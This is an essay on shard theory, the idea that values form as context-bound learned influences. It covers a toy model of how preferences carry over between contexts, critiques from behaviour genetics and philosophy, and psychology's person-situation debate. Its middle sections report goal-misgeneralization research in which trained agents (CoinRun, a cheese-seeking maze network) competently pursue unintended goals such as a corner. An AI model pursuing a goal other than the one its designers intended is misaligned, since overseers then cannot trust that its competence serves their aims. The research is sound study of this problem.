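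Her preference in the kitchen rises by η + η = 2η. In the garden it rises only by η, through the shared feature, the pouch. The general formula for the share that carries over is:

(x<sub>A</sub> · x<sub>B</sub>) / (x<sub>A</sub> · x<sub>A</sub>) = 1/2

If all weights start at zero and η is 0.2, her chance of reaching rises from 50% to about 60% in the kitchen and 55% in the garden. It stays at 50% elsewhere if there is no pouch.

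Now suppose the child is scolded for reaching in the garden, which subtracts η from the weight of each feature present there. The two updates add up to (0, η, −η). The changes to the pouch's weight cancel, leaving the child with a preference of η for reaching in the kitchen and −η for reaching in the garden, and nothing in the learning rule reconciles the two.

How much of a preference carries over depends on how many features the contexts share. If the pouch contributes k features (its colour, shape, straw and so on) and each place still contributes one, the fraction that carries over is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one shared feature, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Opposite preferences also become harder to maintain. With nine shared features, a reward in the kitchen and a scolding in the garden still leave preferences of η and −η, but the reward alone would have raised the kitchen preference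 by 10η.

Varied experience has a similar effect even if the pouch contributes only one feature. Suppose the child gets one update in each of n places, and each update adds η to the pouch's weight and to that place's own weight. Her preference is then (n + 1)η in a familiar place and nη in a new one, so it is n/(n + 1) as strong in the new place. This ratio is half after one place and 90% after nine.

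Consolidation could begin here, but it requires the child's values to keep the same relative weights everywhere. Suppose that at home her preference for taking juice has strength 6 and her preference for obeying her parents, who have forbidden it, has strength 8, so she obeys. If 90% of the juice preference carries over to a neighbour's house but only 50% of the preference for obedience does, their strengths become 5.4 and 4, and she takes the juice. Both values have generalized, but she now trades one off against the other at a different rate. To keep the relative weights the same, all her values would have to carry over to the same degree.

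In brains and large networks, learning changes the features too, but a closely related calculation works for small updates. The directions in which the weights would move to encourage the action in each context replace (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the overlap between those directions determines how much carries over. Udell notes that shards may share their feature detectors or keep separate ones. If they share all of them, a single model of the world feeds every shard. Otherwise, to the extent that detectors are separate, each shard classifies the world in its own way, which affects behaviour only while that shard is active. The theory doesn't settle which is closer to the truth.

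### What the theory predicts

Shard theory predicts that people will make inconsistent choices. One of Pope and Turner's examples is a shopper who takes a detour to avoid the sweets aisle. The detour makes sense if seeing sweets activates a sweets shard and the shopper plans the route while that shard is inactive. Someone who weighed pleasure against health in the same way everywhere wouldn't need the detour, since they could walk past the sweets without buying any. Similarly, many people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but wouldn't give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner explain this too by the context in which the value was learned, since most of the rewards people have had for helping children came face to face.

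Some of these explanations are incomplete. People often prefer $500 now to $505 slightly later, but choose the $505 when both payments are far off. Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant payments activate different shards, but admit that they have no satisfying explanation of why this would happen. The explanations also all cover behaviour that psychologists and economists already knew about, so they are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be.

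Shard theory also predicts that values formed early should have a lasting influence. A child who likes juice seeks it out, gets more rewards for drinking it and comes to like it more. Her first values therefore affect which rewards she gets later, so two children with the same brain could develop different values if they had the same experiences in a different order. Even the earliest values form after birth, because on this account a value has to refer to something in the child's model of the world, and a newborn doesn't have such a model.

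The theory also predicts that most people will be only weakly attached to reward itself, for the same reason as Turner's cleaning robot. The baby who turns around to find the pouch is thinking about juice, not her sugar circuit. Pope and Turner accept that some shards may form around pleasant experiences themselves, but they expect even self-declared hedonists to care about other things.

Work on models of learning in animals and people complicates this last prediction. Reinforcement learning researchers use "value" for an estimate of future reward, which is different from a shard. Policy-gradient methods choose actions without consulting such estimates, so some critics of value-based models of behaviour prefer them. But Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that these methods still need value to learn. The baseline in Williams's formula is a simple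 case. A brain that learned this way might therefore keep track of reward somewhere even if none of its shards referred to it. We can't tell from a child's early indifference to her sugar circuit whether her brain's planning could later come to use that information.

### Innate drives and heritability

In the most detailed objection, *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that shard theory is close to a blank-slate view, in which experience shapes nearly everything in the mind, and that behaviour genetics contradicts it. The heritability of a trait is the fraction of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, drawn from studies of more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically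 made almost no difference. Miller reports that political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable.

Miller adds that if genes only set up simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall with age. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

Pope replied that the theory is about how genes influence values, not how much, and that Pope already put the heritability of any given trait at roughly 50%. Steven Byrnes, whose writing on the brain had inspired the assumption about random wiring, explained why heritability might rise with age. For example, a girl's inborn rewards might make her receptive to authoritarian politics, but she is sheltered and doesn't hear the arguments for it until she is an adult, when she meets more people, reads more and finds the arguments appealing. People with similar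 inborn rewards would drift toward similar values, but only after they had time to find them. Byrnes also pointed out that inborn rewards can change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

These replies are convincing about the numbers. But heritability measures differences between people and is weak evidence about mechanism. Genes determine that humans have two feet, yet the heritability of the number of feet is low, because nearly everyone has two and the exceptions are often due to accidents. A heritability of 0.49 for a political attitude is compatible both with genes that build the attitude directly and with genes that only adjust what a person finds rewarding. The essay *Heritability*, which generally defends such research, also warns against expecting these studies to lead straight to clear explanations of how a trait comes about.

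Miller and Pope also disagree about what genes can build. Pope had argued that the genome can't make people fear death by wiring the concept of death to a fear circuit, because each brain learns the concept for itself and stores it in different neurons. Miller answered that by this logic evolution couldn't produce a spine or a retina either, since no mechanism scans finished organs and writes their design back into the genes. This misses Pope's point, because genes can build a retina without finding anything the individual has learned, but a circuit that responds to thoughts of death has to connect to a learned concept. It could still connect indirectly, for example by responding to some cue that usually accompanies such thoughts.

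Instincts are a more serious problem for shard theory than heritability. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water, even if they previously learned to avoid them. Hormonal changes during pregnancy lead a mother animal to groom her first litter as soon as it is born, though she has never been rewarded for it. When a reader raised these two cases, Turner conceded that they count against a version of the theory that relies only on reward and prediction. Turner could also only guess at the causes of romantic jealousy, suggesting imitation and painful experiences of being left alone.

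Shard theory can accommodate instincts by adding more inborn circuits. Byrnes thinks human reward circuitry is intricate and objects to calling it "crude", although describing a person's learned desires would still take far more detail than describing that circuitry. But the more the inborn circuits do, the less the juice example explains. An account of human kindness or jealousy would then depend mostly on what those circuits reward, which nobody has specified.

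### Learning without rewards of one's own

People also acquire values in ways that aren't much like the juice example. A child imitates her older brother, a teenager takes up a cause after reading a book, and an adult changes her diet because of an argument about animals. None of them needs to have been rewarded for the new behaviour first. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their account leaves out imitation, culture and moral reflection, and intended to address these later.

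This is a large omission if the question is whether values remain separate. Deliberate thought can bring together experiences from very different settings. Someone reaching for a colleague's juice at work may stop because she remembers a lecture on fairness from school, even though the two settings have little in common on the surface. In the calculation above, reflection can add a shared feature ("this belongs to someone else") that neither situation displays openly. But people don't always follow their conscious plans, as when someone on a diet eats the cake in front of them.

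Udell also finds it puzzling that people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new punishment. If credit assignment is a simple inborn mechanism, growing wiser shouldn't improve it. Udell suggests that people may influence their own learning by choosing which thoughts to rehearse, but describes this as underexplained.

### Values in the way people divide up their options

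The philosopher Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, asks where values are located in a mind that learns by reinforcement. Aronowitz thinks the simple answer, that a person values whatever she experiences reward from, is incomplete. The paper's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which leads to different meals than "spicy or mild?" would.

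Masha's question comes from her state space, the way she divides the world into situations and options before she starts choosing. Aronowitz argues that people's state spaces reflect more than what they currently find rewarding. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb. Habits, places and abandoned beliefs can also shape these divisions.

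Aronowitz counts Masha's state space as part of what she values because it influences what she eats and nobody derived it from her present rewards. Aronowitz therefore describes her as ambivalent. She could resolve the conflict by dropping the old question or by returning to some of her old concerns. Aronowitz agrees that an artificial agent's state space could reflect its values without being part of them, if its designers chose a reward and then worked out the best state space for earning it. The state space would then add nothing to what the reward already determines. In a hedge maze, for example, an agent built to trim the hedges has to represent their height, while an agent built to find the exit needs only a floor plan.

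Whether an influence on Masha's choices counts as one of her values is debatable. If she laughed and dropped the question as soon as a friend pointed it out, most people would call it a habit. Pope and Turner's broad definition would still make it a value, since it is a learned influence on decisions. Masha's case supports their view that old learning can outlast the motives behind it. It also illustrates an influence that the bidding story neglects. Shards can bid only on plans the person considers, so whatever determines which plans come to mind affects the outcome. State spaces also affect how lessons spread. Someone who sorts meals into meat and dairy will tend to apply a bad experience with one dairy dish to other dairy dishes, because she sees them as sharing a feature.

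De Font Reaulx defends evidentialism, which conflicts more directly with shard theory. On this view, minds represent a quantity of basic value and aim at it, and reward signals are evidence of how much of it something has. Like Turner, De Font Reaulx holds that the reward signal isn't itself the goal. But under evidentialism the learner has a single target from the start, whereas in shard theory it has many separate influences that may merge later.

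The two views could make different predictions when people know that a reward is misleading. Someone who treats rewards as evidence should discount the pleasure of a drug once she understands how it acts on her brain, as she would discount a reading from a thermometer she knows is broken. If rewards simply strengthen whatever came before them, her knowledge wouldn't protect her once she had taken the drug. Addiction among well-informed people fits the strengthening view better, although a defender of the evidence view could say that the part of the brain that weighs the evidence lacks access to what the person knows.

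### How anyone could test it

Critics have complained that shard theory can explain almost anything. There is no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a brain or a network. Pope and Turner tried to show that the theory rules things out by inventing a false claim, that people become timid among tall sunflowers. They argued that the theory gives no reason to expect this, because people have no history of rewards connecting sunflowers with timidity. A reader objected that one could make up such a history, with sunflowers as a symbol of calm places far from school and work. Turner reasonably asked how those experiences would produce timidity in particular, but the exchange shows how much the theory's predictions depend on the history one assumes. Pope and Turner also found a pigeon experiment whose results seemed to contradict their explanation of why people stick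 with failing projects.

When asked what would falsify the theory, Turner said it would fail if the brain didn't use reinforcement learning, or if specialized modules shaped by evolution explained most of human psychology. This is a weak test, since many other theories make the same assumptions about the brain and human psychology. Udell, though a supporter, wrote in 2022 that the attempt would probably not work out.

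A stronger test would keep the learner the same, change its history of rewards and check whether its values change as predicted. Researchers can't do this with children because they can't fully observe or control a child's rewards. They can do it with an artificial network, and can also look inside the network afterwards. Turner eventually stopped writing about the theory and looked for situational values in a small network trained to solve mazes.

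## A maze-solving network that pursues two different things

The network that Turner's team examined came from an earlier project on how trained agents go wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an agent in an unfamiliar setting may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. This can happen even if the reward function is exactly what the designers intended, unlike the one for Knox's self-driving car, because two goals can earn the same reward throughout training.

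Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level went on to collect them anywhere.

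The CoinRun agent had an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the critic's estimate was highest. The agent estimated future reward but didn't steer by that estimate, which fits Turner's view that reward need not become the goal.

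In another game, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers also trained networks with the cheese placed at random within a larger top-right region. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese elsewhere, but location still had some influence on where it went until the region was quite large.

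### When the mouse goes to the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner supervised, examines a network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every point of an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze, and has no memory of earlier steps.

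The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a square the team calls the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. In the others, it often went toward the corner and occasionally to neither place.

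Three distances helped to predict the outcome, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

A statistical model using these distances was right in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so the model made a little over a third fewer errors. Some errors were unavoidable because the network outputs probabilities, which makes its moves partly random. The distance from cheese to corner contributed most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other distances lowered it by less than one percentage point.

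The last distance on the list is the most interesting because the mouse has to walk around the walls, so an agent that simply wanted cheese soon would care about the number of steps, not how close the cheese looked. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking for this effect because shard theory suggests that seeing nearby cheese could activate a cheese-seeking influence.

However, visual distance is also the least reliable of the three factors. The team repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, using about 550 mazes for each. Greater step distance and greater distance from the corner made cheese-seeking less likely in all 13. Greater visual distance made it less likely in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one. The networks trained with a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

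The visual effect matters because the other two could come from a single utility function. An agent could consistently value cheese more when it lies near the corner, and discount rewards that take longer to reach. It would be stranger for the value of an outcome to depend on how far away the cheese looked from a fork in the path. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues multiple context-dependent goals. The behaviour clearly shows two pulls whose relative strength depends on the layout, but it is weaker evidence that no fixed ranking of outcomes could produce the same choices.

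### Editing the network

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The team looked through them and found eleven with high values where the cheese was. To test whether these channels encoded the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

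Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, the difference was much smaller. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the values came from mazes with cheese in random places and by 0.88% when they came from mazes with cheese in the same place. The same replacements in eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by about 0.6%, so the cheese-tracking channels seem to carry some other information too.

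The team then set a single number in channel 55, one of these channels, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly there. In 13 × 13 mazes the average was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all eleven channels. This is only partial control, since with a probability of 0.647 at each of ten moves, the mouse would follow the direct route without an error about 1% of the time. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

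The team also edited the network using differences between its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a picture. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every step made moves toward the cheese much less likely in 100 test mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects, which suggests that the network's pursuit of the cheese and its pursuit of the corner depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

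It is less clear that the team edited the network's goals. The eleven channels might only register where the cheese is, while other parts of the network determine how attractive it is. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding the vector would do nothing if the network already registered the cheese. On this reading, the edit to channel 55 made the network register cheese where there was none, without changing its attraction to cheese. The team's original post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that setting all of channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking only slightly. It also corrects the team's initial view that the network's goals were a combination of getting cheese and going to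 the top right, because too many routes fitted neither goal.

### Whether small agents rank things consistently

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested consistency more directly. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most of the agents then trained further with another object. Afterwards, the researchers offered each agent every pair from 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

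If an agent's preferences are consistent, one score per object should predict all its choices. Brown and Young assumed that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds of choosing one object over the other. An agent that picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, should then pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not reward this consistency, because each training maze contained only one object.

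This result is consistent with consolidation but doesn't establish it, because the test averages over mazes. An agent that preferred crosses when they were nearby and rings when they were far away could still have a coherent average ranking. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the maze network's sensitivity to distance. A test of consolidation would also have to check whether the scores stay the same when the situation changes.

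Brown and Young could also predict much of the ranking from the agent's training history. In a simplified version of their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the rewarded object's value reaches a target. If the target is 4, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2, so training on red rings next adds only 1 each to "red" and "ring". The agent ends up with "red" at 3, "cross" at 2 and "ring" at 1. If it had trained only on red rings, "red" and "ring" would both be 2.

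The real agents showed the same three effects. They kept valuing features from the first stage, valued a repeated feature more, and valued a new feature less if it came with one they already valued. Shard theory also predicts that early values last. But a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study also used just one type of network and one training run for each sequence of objects.

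### From the corner to the cheese

Langosco's mouse had finished training before anyone studied it, so its behaviour couldn't show which goal it had learned first. Later researchers tracked an agent's learning during training in a simpler setting, an open grid of 11 × 11 squares. They adapted the setting from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which found that an agent was less likely to learn the wrong goal if training concentrated on the levels where it fell furthest short of the best possible return, though it sometimes still did.

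Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents on this grid with REINFORCE. In a typical setup, the cheese was in a random place in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Training went through three stages with rapid changes between them. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, whatever it saw. It then went to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

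The researchers explain this order with a theory of an idealized learner that prefers the policy with the lowest value of:

n G + λ log n

- n is the number of attempts the learner has seen.
- G is the policy's regret, the amount by which its average return falls short of the best possible.
- λ is the policy's complexity, which the researchers estimate from how sensitive the regret is to small changes in the weights.

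The regret term grows faster with n, so the idealized learner can favor a simple policy with some regret early on and a complex policy with less regret later. The average complexity estimates for the three stages were 28, 126 and 329. If corner-seeking has 0.1 more regret than cheese-seeking, the learner switches to cheese-seeking when n / log n reaches (329 − 126) / 0.1 = 2,030, which is after about 20,000 attempts. If the difference is 0.2, it switches after about 9,300. These regret figures are invented, and nobody has proved that ordinary training behaves like this learner. But the theory correctly predicted that regret would fall and complexity would rise in sudden steps.

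On this account, a wrong goal may be a temporary stage in training. If the researchers had stopped a typical run after about 2,000 updates, they would have had a network that was good at reaching the corner. If the cheese is always in the corner, more training doesn't help, because going to the corner already earns the maximum reward.

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), the same group estimated how the complexity of each part of these agents' networks would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common. When cheese-seeking first appeared, the mouse behaved almost perfectly from every position, but in these estimates the positions where going to the corner had already led to the cheese formed one group and the rest formed another. The researchers suggest that the network was using a mixture of two algorithms. With more training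 the groups merged, although the behaviour hardly changed.

This resembles consolidation on a very small scale, but another measurement suggests otherwise. The researchers calculated how strongly they had to push the network's activations to make the mouse turn away from the cheese. Some directions required a stronger push than others, and this difference persisted to the end of training. The difference was larger in runs that skipped the corner-seeking stage, so it can't simply be left over from corner-seeking. The researchers have no explanation for it.

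They did find a likely route from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking. In some starting positions, the cheese was right next to the corner and the mouse was against a wall, so running to the corner would leave the mouse one square short of the cheese. Removing these positions reduced the share of training runs that reached the cheese-seeking stage from 91% to 67%. Removing the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner made no significant difference. Presumably a single stray step near the corner could earn a reward, and cheese-seeking spread from there.

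### Networks that can plan

The maze network is weak evidence about more capable systems. It chooses each move from a single picture, so it can't remember a plan or detect that it has changed course. Its training also gave it no reason to reconcile the two pulls, because the cheese was always near the corner and a mouse drawn to both places lost almost no reward. The argument for consolidation is about systems that have to act well in many unfamiliar situations, where conflicting values would hurt their performance. The maze network was never trained under those conditions, so it can show that context-bound pulls arise, but not that they would survive.

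*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a more capable small network, which has memory and plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Its channels represent the direction in which to push a box from each square, and it builds a plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, the network erases the last few steps, and an alternative can replace them. Researchers could train a network like this with all the targets near one corner, then move the targets and see whether its plans still lead to that corner.

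## People across situations: what psychology found about consistency

Psychologists have observed people in different situations to see how consistently they behave. The low consistency they found led to the person-situation debate over whether personality or circumstances better explain what people do. The debate occupied much of psychology in the 1970s and early 1980s, and philosophers took it up in the late 1990s. This evidence is relevant to shard theory, which began as a theory of human values, and nobody collected it with the theory in mind.

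Psychologists usually measure consistency with a correlation, which is 1 if people's scores in one situation perfectly predict their scores in another, and 0 if they don't help predict them at all. If the children who are most honest in class are also the most honest at sport, honesty in the two settings is highly correlated. The correlation can be high even if the whole group is less honest at sport, because it depends on how each child compares with the others.

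### Low correlations between situations

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published a study in which they gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one kind of test, the children marked their own work without knowing that the researchers had already copied their answers. Children who cheated on one test were only somewhat more likely than others to cheat on a different one, with correlations averaging roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The philosopher John Doris's chapter *Character and Consistency* quotes Hartshorne and May's conclusion that honesty is "a function of the situation" rather than an inner entity.

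A year later, Theodore Newcomb published a study of how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of things like how much each boy talked at the table. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14. Mischel (2004) writes in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to switch careers to social psychology.

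Walter Mischel's 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, reviewed decades of similar findings and argued that psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Many readers took it as an attack on the idea of personality itself. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, that attack was based on the claim that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom exceed 0.30, or 0.40 at most. With a correlation of 0.30, knowing how a person behaved in one situation helps predict how they will behave in another, but the prediction will often be wrong. If half of a group helps in each of two situations, someone who helped in the first has a 65% chance of helping in the second, compared with 35% for someone who didn't.

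### Experiments on helping and obedience

Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used this research against virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts good character at the centre of morality. A compassionate person is usually understood to be someone who acts compassionately in many circumstances, including difficult ones. Doris (1998) argues in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* that most people have no such traits, only "local" ones that may be extremely narrow. For example, someone might reliably help a stranger pick up dropped papers, but only after finding a coin. In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) bases this position, called situationism, on experiments in which small changes in circumstances had large effects.

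The coin comes from a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, which Doris describes in the chapter *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*. They left a dime in the return slot of a public telephone for some callers but not others. As each caller left the booth, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who found nothing.

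Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 18 of 24 reported the smoke within four minutes. When two other people in the room ignored it on the researchers' instructions, only 1 of 10 students reported it. In a related experiment, students heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from behind a curtain. Of the students waiting alone, 70% offered help, compared with 7% of those waiting beside a stranger who didn't react. When two real participants who didn't know each other waited together, at least one helped in 40% of pairs. If each had acted as people did alone, the figure would have been 1 − 0.3² = 91%.

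Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at a theological seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who thought they were early, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those who thought they were on time and 10% of those who thought they were late. Measures of the students' type of religiosity hardly predicted who would stop.

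Stanley Milgram tested whether people would harm someone when told to. Participants believed they were helping with a study of memory by giving a man in another room a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The man was an actor and felt nothing, but participants heard recorded screams and demands to stop. If they hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat told them to continue. In one version, 26 of 40 participants went up to 450 volts. When Milgram asked other people how far they would go themselves, the average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go beyond 300.

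These findings have held up unevenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that the dime study had replication problems, although many other studies of mood and helping have found a similar pattern. Milgram's result seems to have held up better. In a replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, which stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% of participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version.

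Bystanders look better in research outside the laboratory. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed security-camera recordings of 219 conflicts in public places in three countries, and at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. But on average fewer than four of the about 16 people present stepped in, so most individuals did nothing.

As Doris acknowledges, most of these experiments also observed each person only once, so they can't directly show whether anyone has consistent traits. Suppose each seminary student has a fixed readiness to help, and being late makes helping harder for all of them. Hurry would then change what most students did without changing how they ranked in helpfulness. Doris argues indirectly that because situations vary widely in how much they favour helping, people will help in some and not in others. This is probably true, but it would also be true of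 these imaginary students. The evidence that people's rankings change between situations comes from studies like Newcomb's.

### Averages, effect sizes and daily behaviour

Seymour Epstein, who defended the idea of personality traits, argued in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as one exam question is a poor measure of a student. Averaging over many acts should give a better measure. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from the early twentieth century, gives the size of the improvement.

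Suppose each score is the sum of a personal part, which is the same in every situation, and a part peculiar to one situation. Scale the scores so that their variance, a measure of how much they differ between people, is 1. If scores in two single situations have a correlation of r, the personal part has a variance of r and the other part has a variance of 1 − r. An average over k situations keeps the whole of the personal part, but the variance of the other part shrinks to (1 − r)/k because its ups and downs partly cancel. If we take two such averages over different sets of situations, their correlation is the personal part's share of the variance:

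r<sub>k</sub> = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For r = 0.20 and k = 20, this is 4/4.8, or about 0.83. Even Newcomb's 0.14 would become about 0.77 for averages over 21 situations. Real data show much the same pattern. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Larsen reports on 42 people who described their feelings and responses on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. People's average levels tended to be highly consistent, though their single responses seldom were.

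However, averaging doesn't make any single act much easier to predict. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a person's average over 20 situations and their behaviour in one new situation is 0.20/√0.24, or about 0.41. Observing more situations cannot raise this above √0.20, or about 0.45. Epstein's opponents could therefore accept the formula and still say that traits are a weak guide to what someone will do next. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but it doesn't explain how the weather changes from day to day.

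David Funder and Daniel Ozer challenged the idea that correlations of 0.30 or 0.40 are small. In 1983 they converted the effects of several famous experiments, including Milgram's and the seminary study, into correlations and got values from about 0.36 to 0.42. Anyone who dismisses personality because its correlations are this size would also have to dismiss the effect of being in a hurry in the seminary study.

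Doris replies that no situationist had claimed that situations determine behaviour almost completely, and some of the experiments have larger effects than the ones Funder and Ozer chose. The same conversion gives about 0.60 for the smoke experiment and 0.85 for the dime experiment. But both samples were small, and later researchers had trouble repeating the dime experiment.

Funder and Ozer's comparison is a good answer to the claim that situations matter and people don't. It doesn't affect the evidence of inconsistency, because a situation's average effect doesn't show how consistent individuals are. If half the children in a school were more honest at sport than in class, and the other half were less honest by the same amount, moving from class to sport would have no average effect, even though each child's honesty would depend on the setting.

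In a study published in 2001, William Fleeson asked people to rate their own behaviour several times a day for a few weeks. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, from very quiet to very outgoing, for example. But people's averages were almost perfectly stable from one part of the study to another. Fleeson concluded that a trait is best understood as a distribution of behaviour. An outgoing person is often quiet, but less often than a shy person is. How much people varied was also stable, and those whose outgoingness varied most responded most to cues such as the number of people around them.

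### Patterns in the variation

Two people can have the same average level of aggression and still behave very differently. Mischel describes one person who is aggressive toward people with less power and friendly toward people with more, and another who does the opposite. If each keeps to the same pattern for years, the average leaves out what is most distinctive about them.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda call such patterns "if... then..." relations, as in "if a superior criticizes her, then she goes quiet". To find out whether these patterns are stable, the two researchers and their colleagues observed children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp, for an average of 167 hours per child. Observers recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave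 them a time-out.

The researchers first compared each child's behaviour with what was normal for that situation, since nearly everyone might get angrier when teased than when praised. They then split the observations into two sets, used each set to draw up a profile of the child across situations, and correlated the two profiles. If a child had only a general level of aggressiveness plus random variation, the profiles would have no stable shape, and these correlations would average zero.

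| Behaviour | Average profile stability, all five situations | Average profile stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less so than average when another child was friendly. Another child was most aggressive, relative to the other children, when someone approached in a friendly way. The patterns for aggression and compliance were just as stable among the three unpleasant situations alone, so the children weren't merely reacting to whether a situation was pleasant. For whining and friendly talk, the correlations among the unpleasant situations were too small to rule out chance.

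These correlations rule out the view that people have only general levels of behaviour with noise around them. But they are moderate at best, and much of the variation had no stable pattern. The camp was a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, especially aggression, so their aggressive patterns may have been more marked than other children's.

A study of 63 Carleton College students found something similar in adults. Researchers observed how conscientious the students were in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but the average stability of their if-then profiles was close to 0.5, while for the others it was negligible. People who think they are consistent may be right, if they mean that they keep responding to the same kind of situation in the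 same way.

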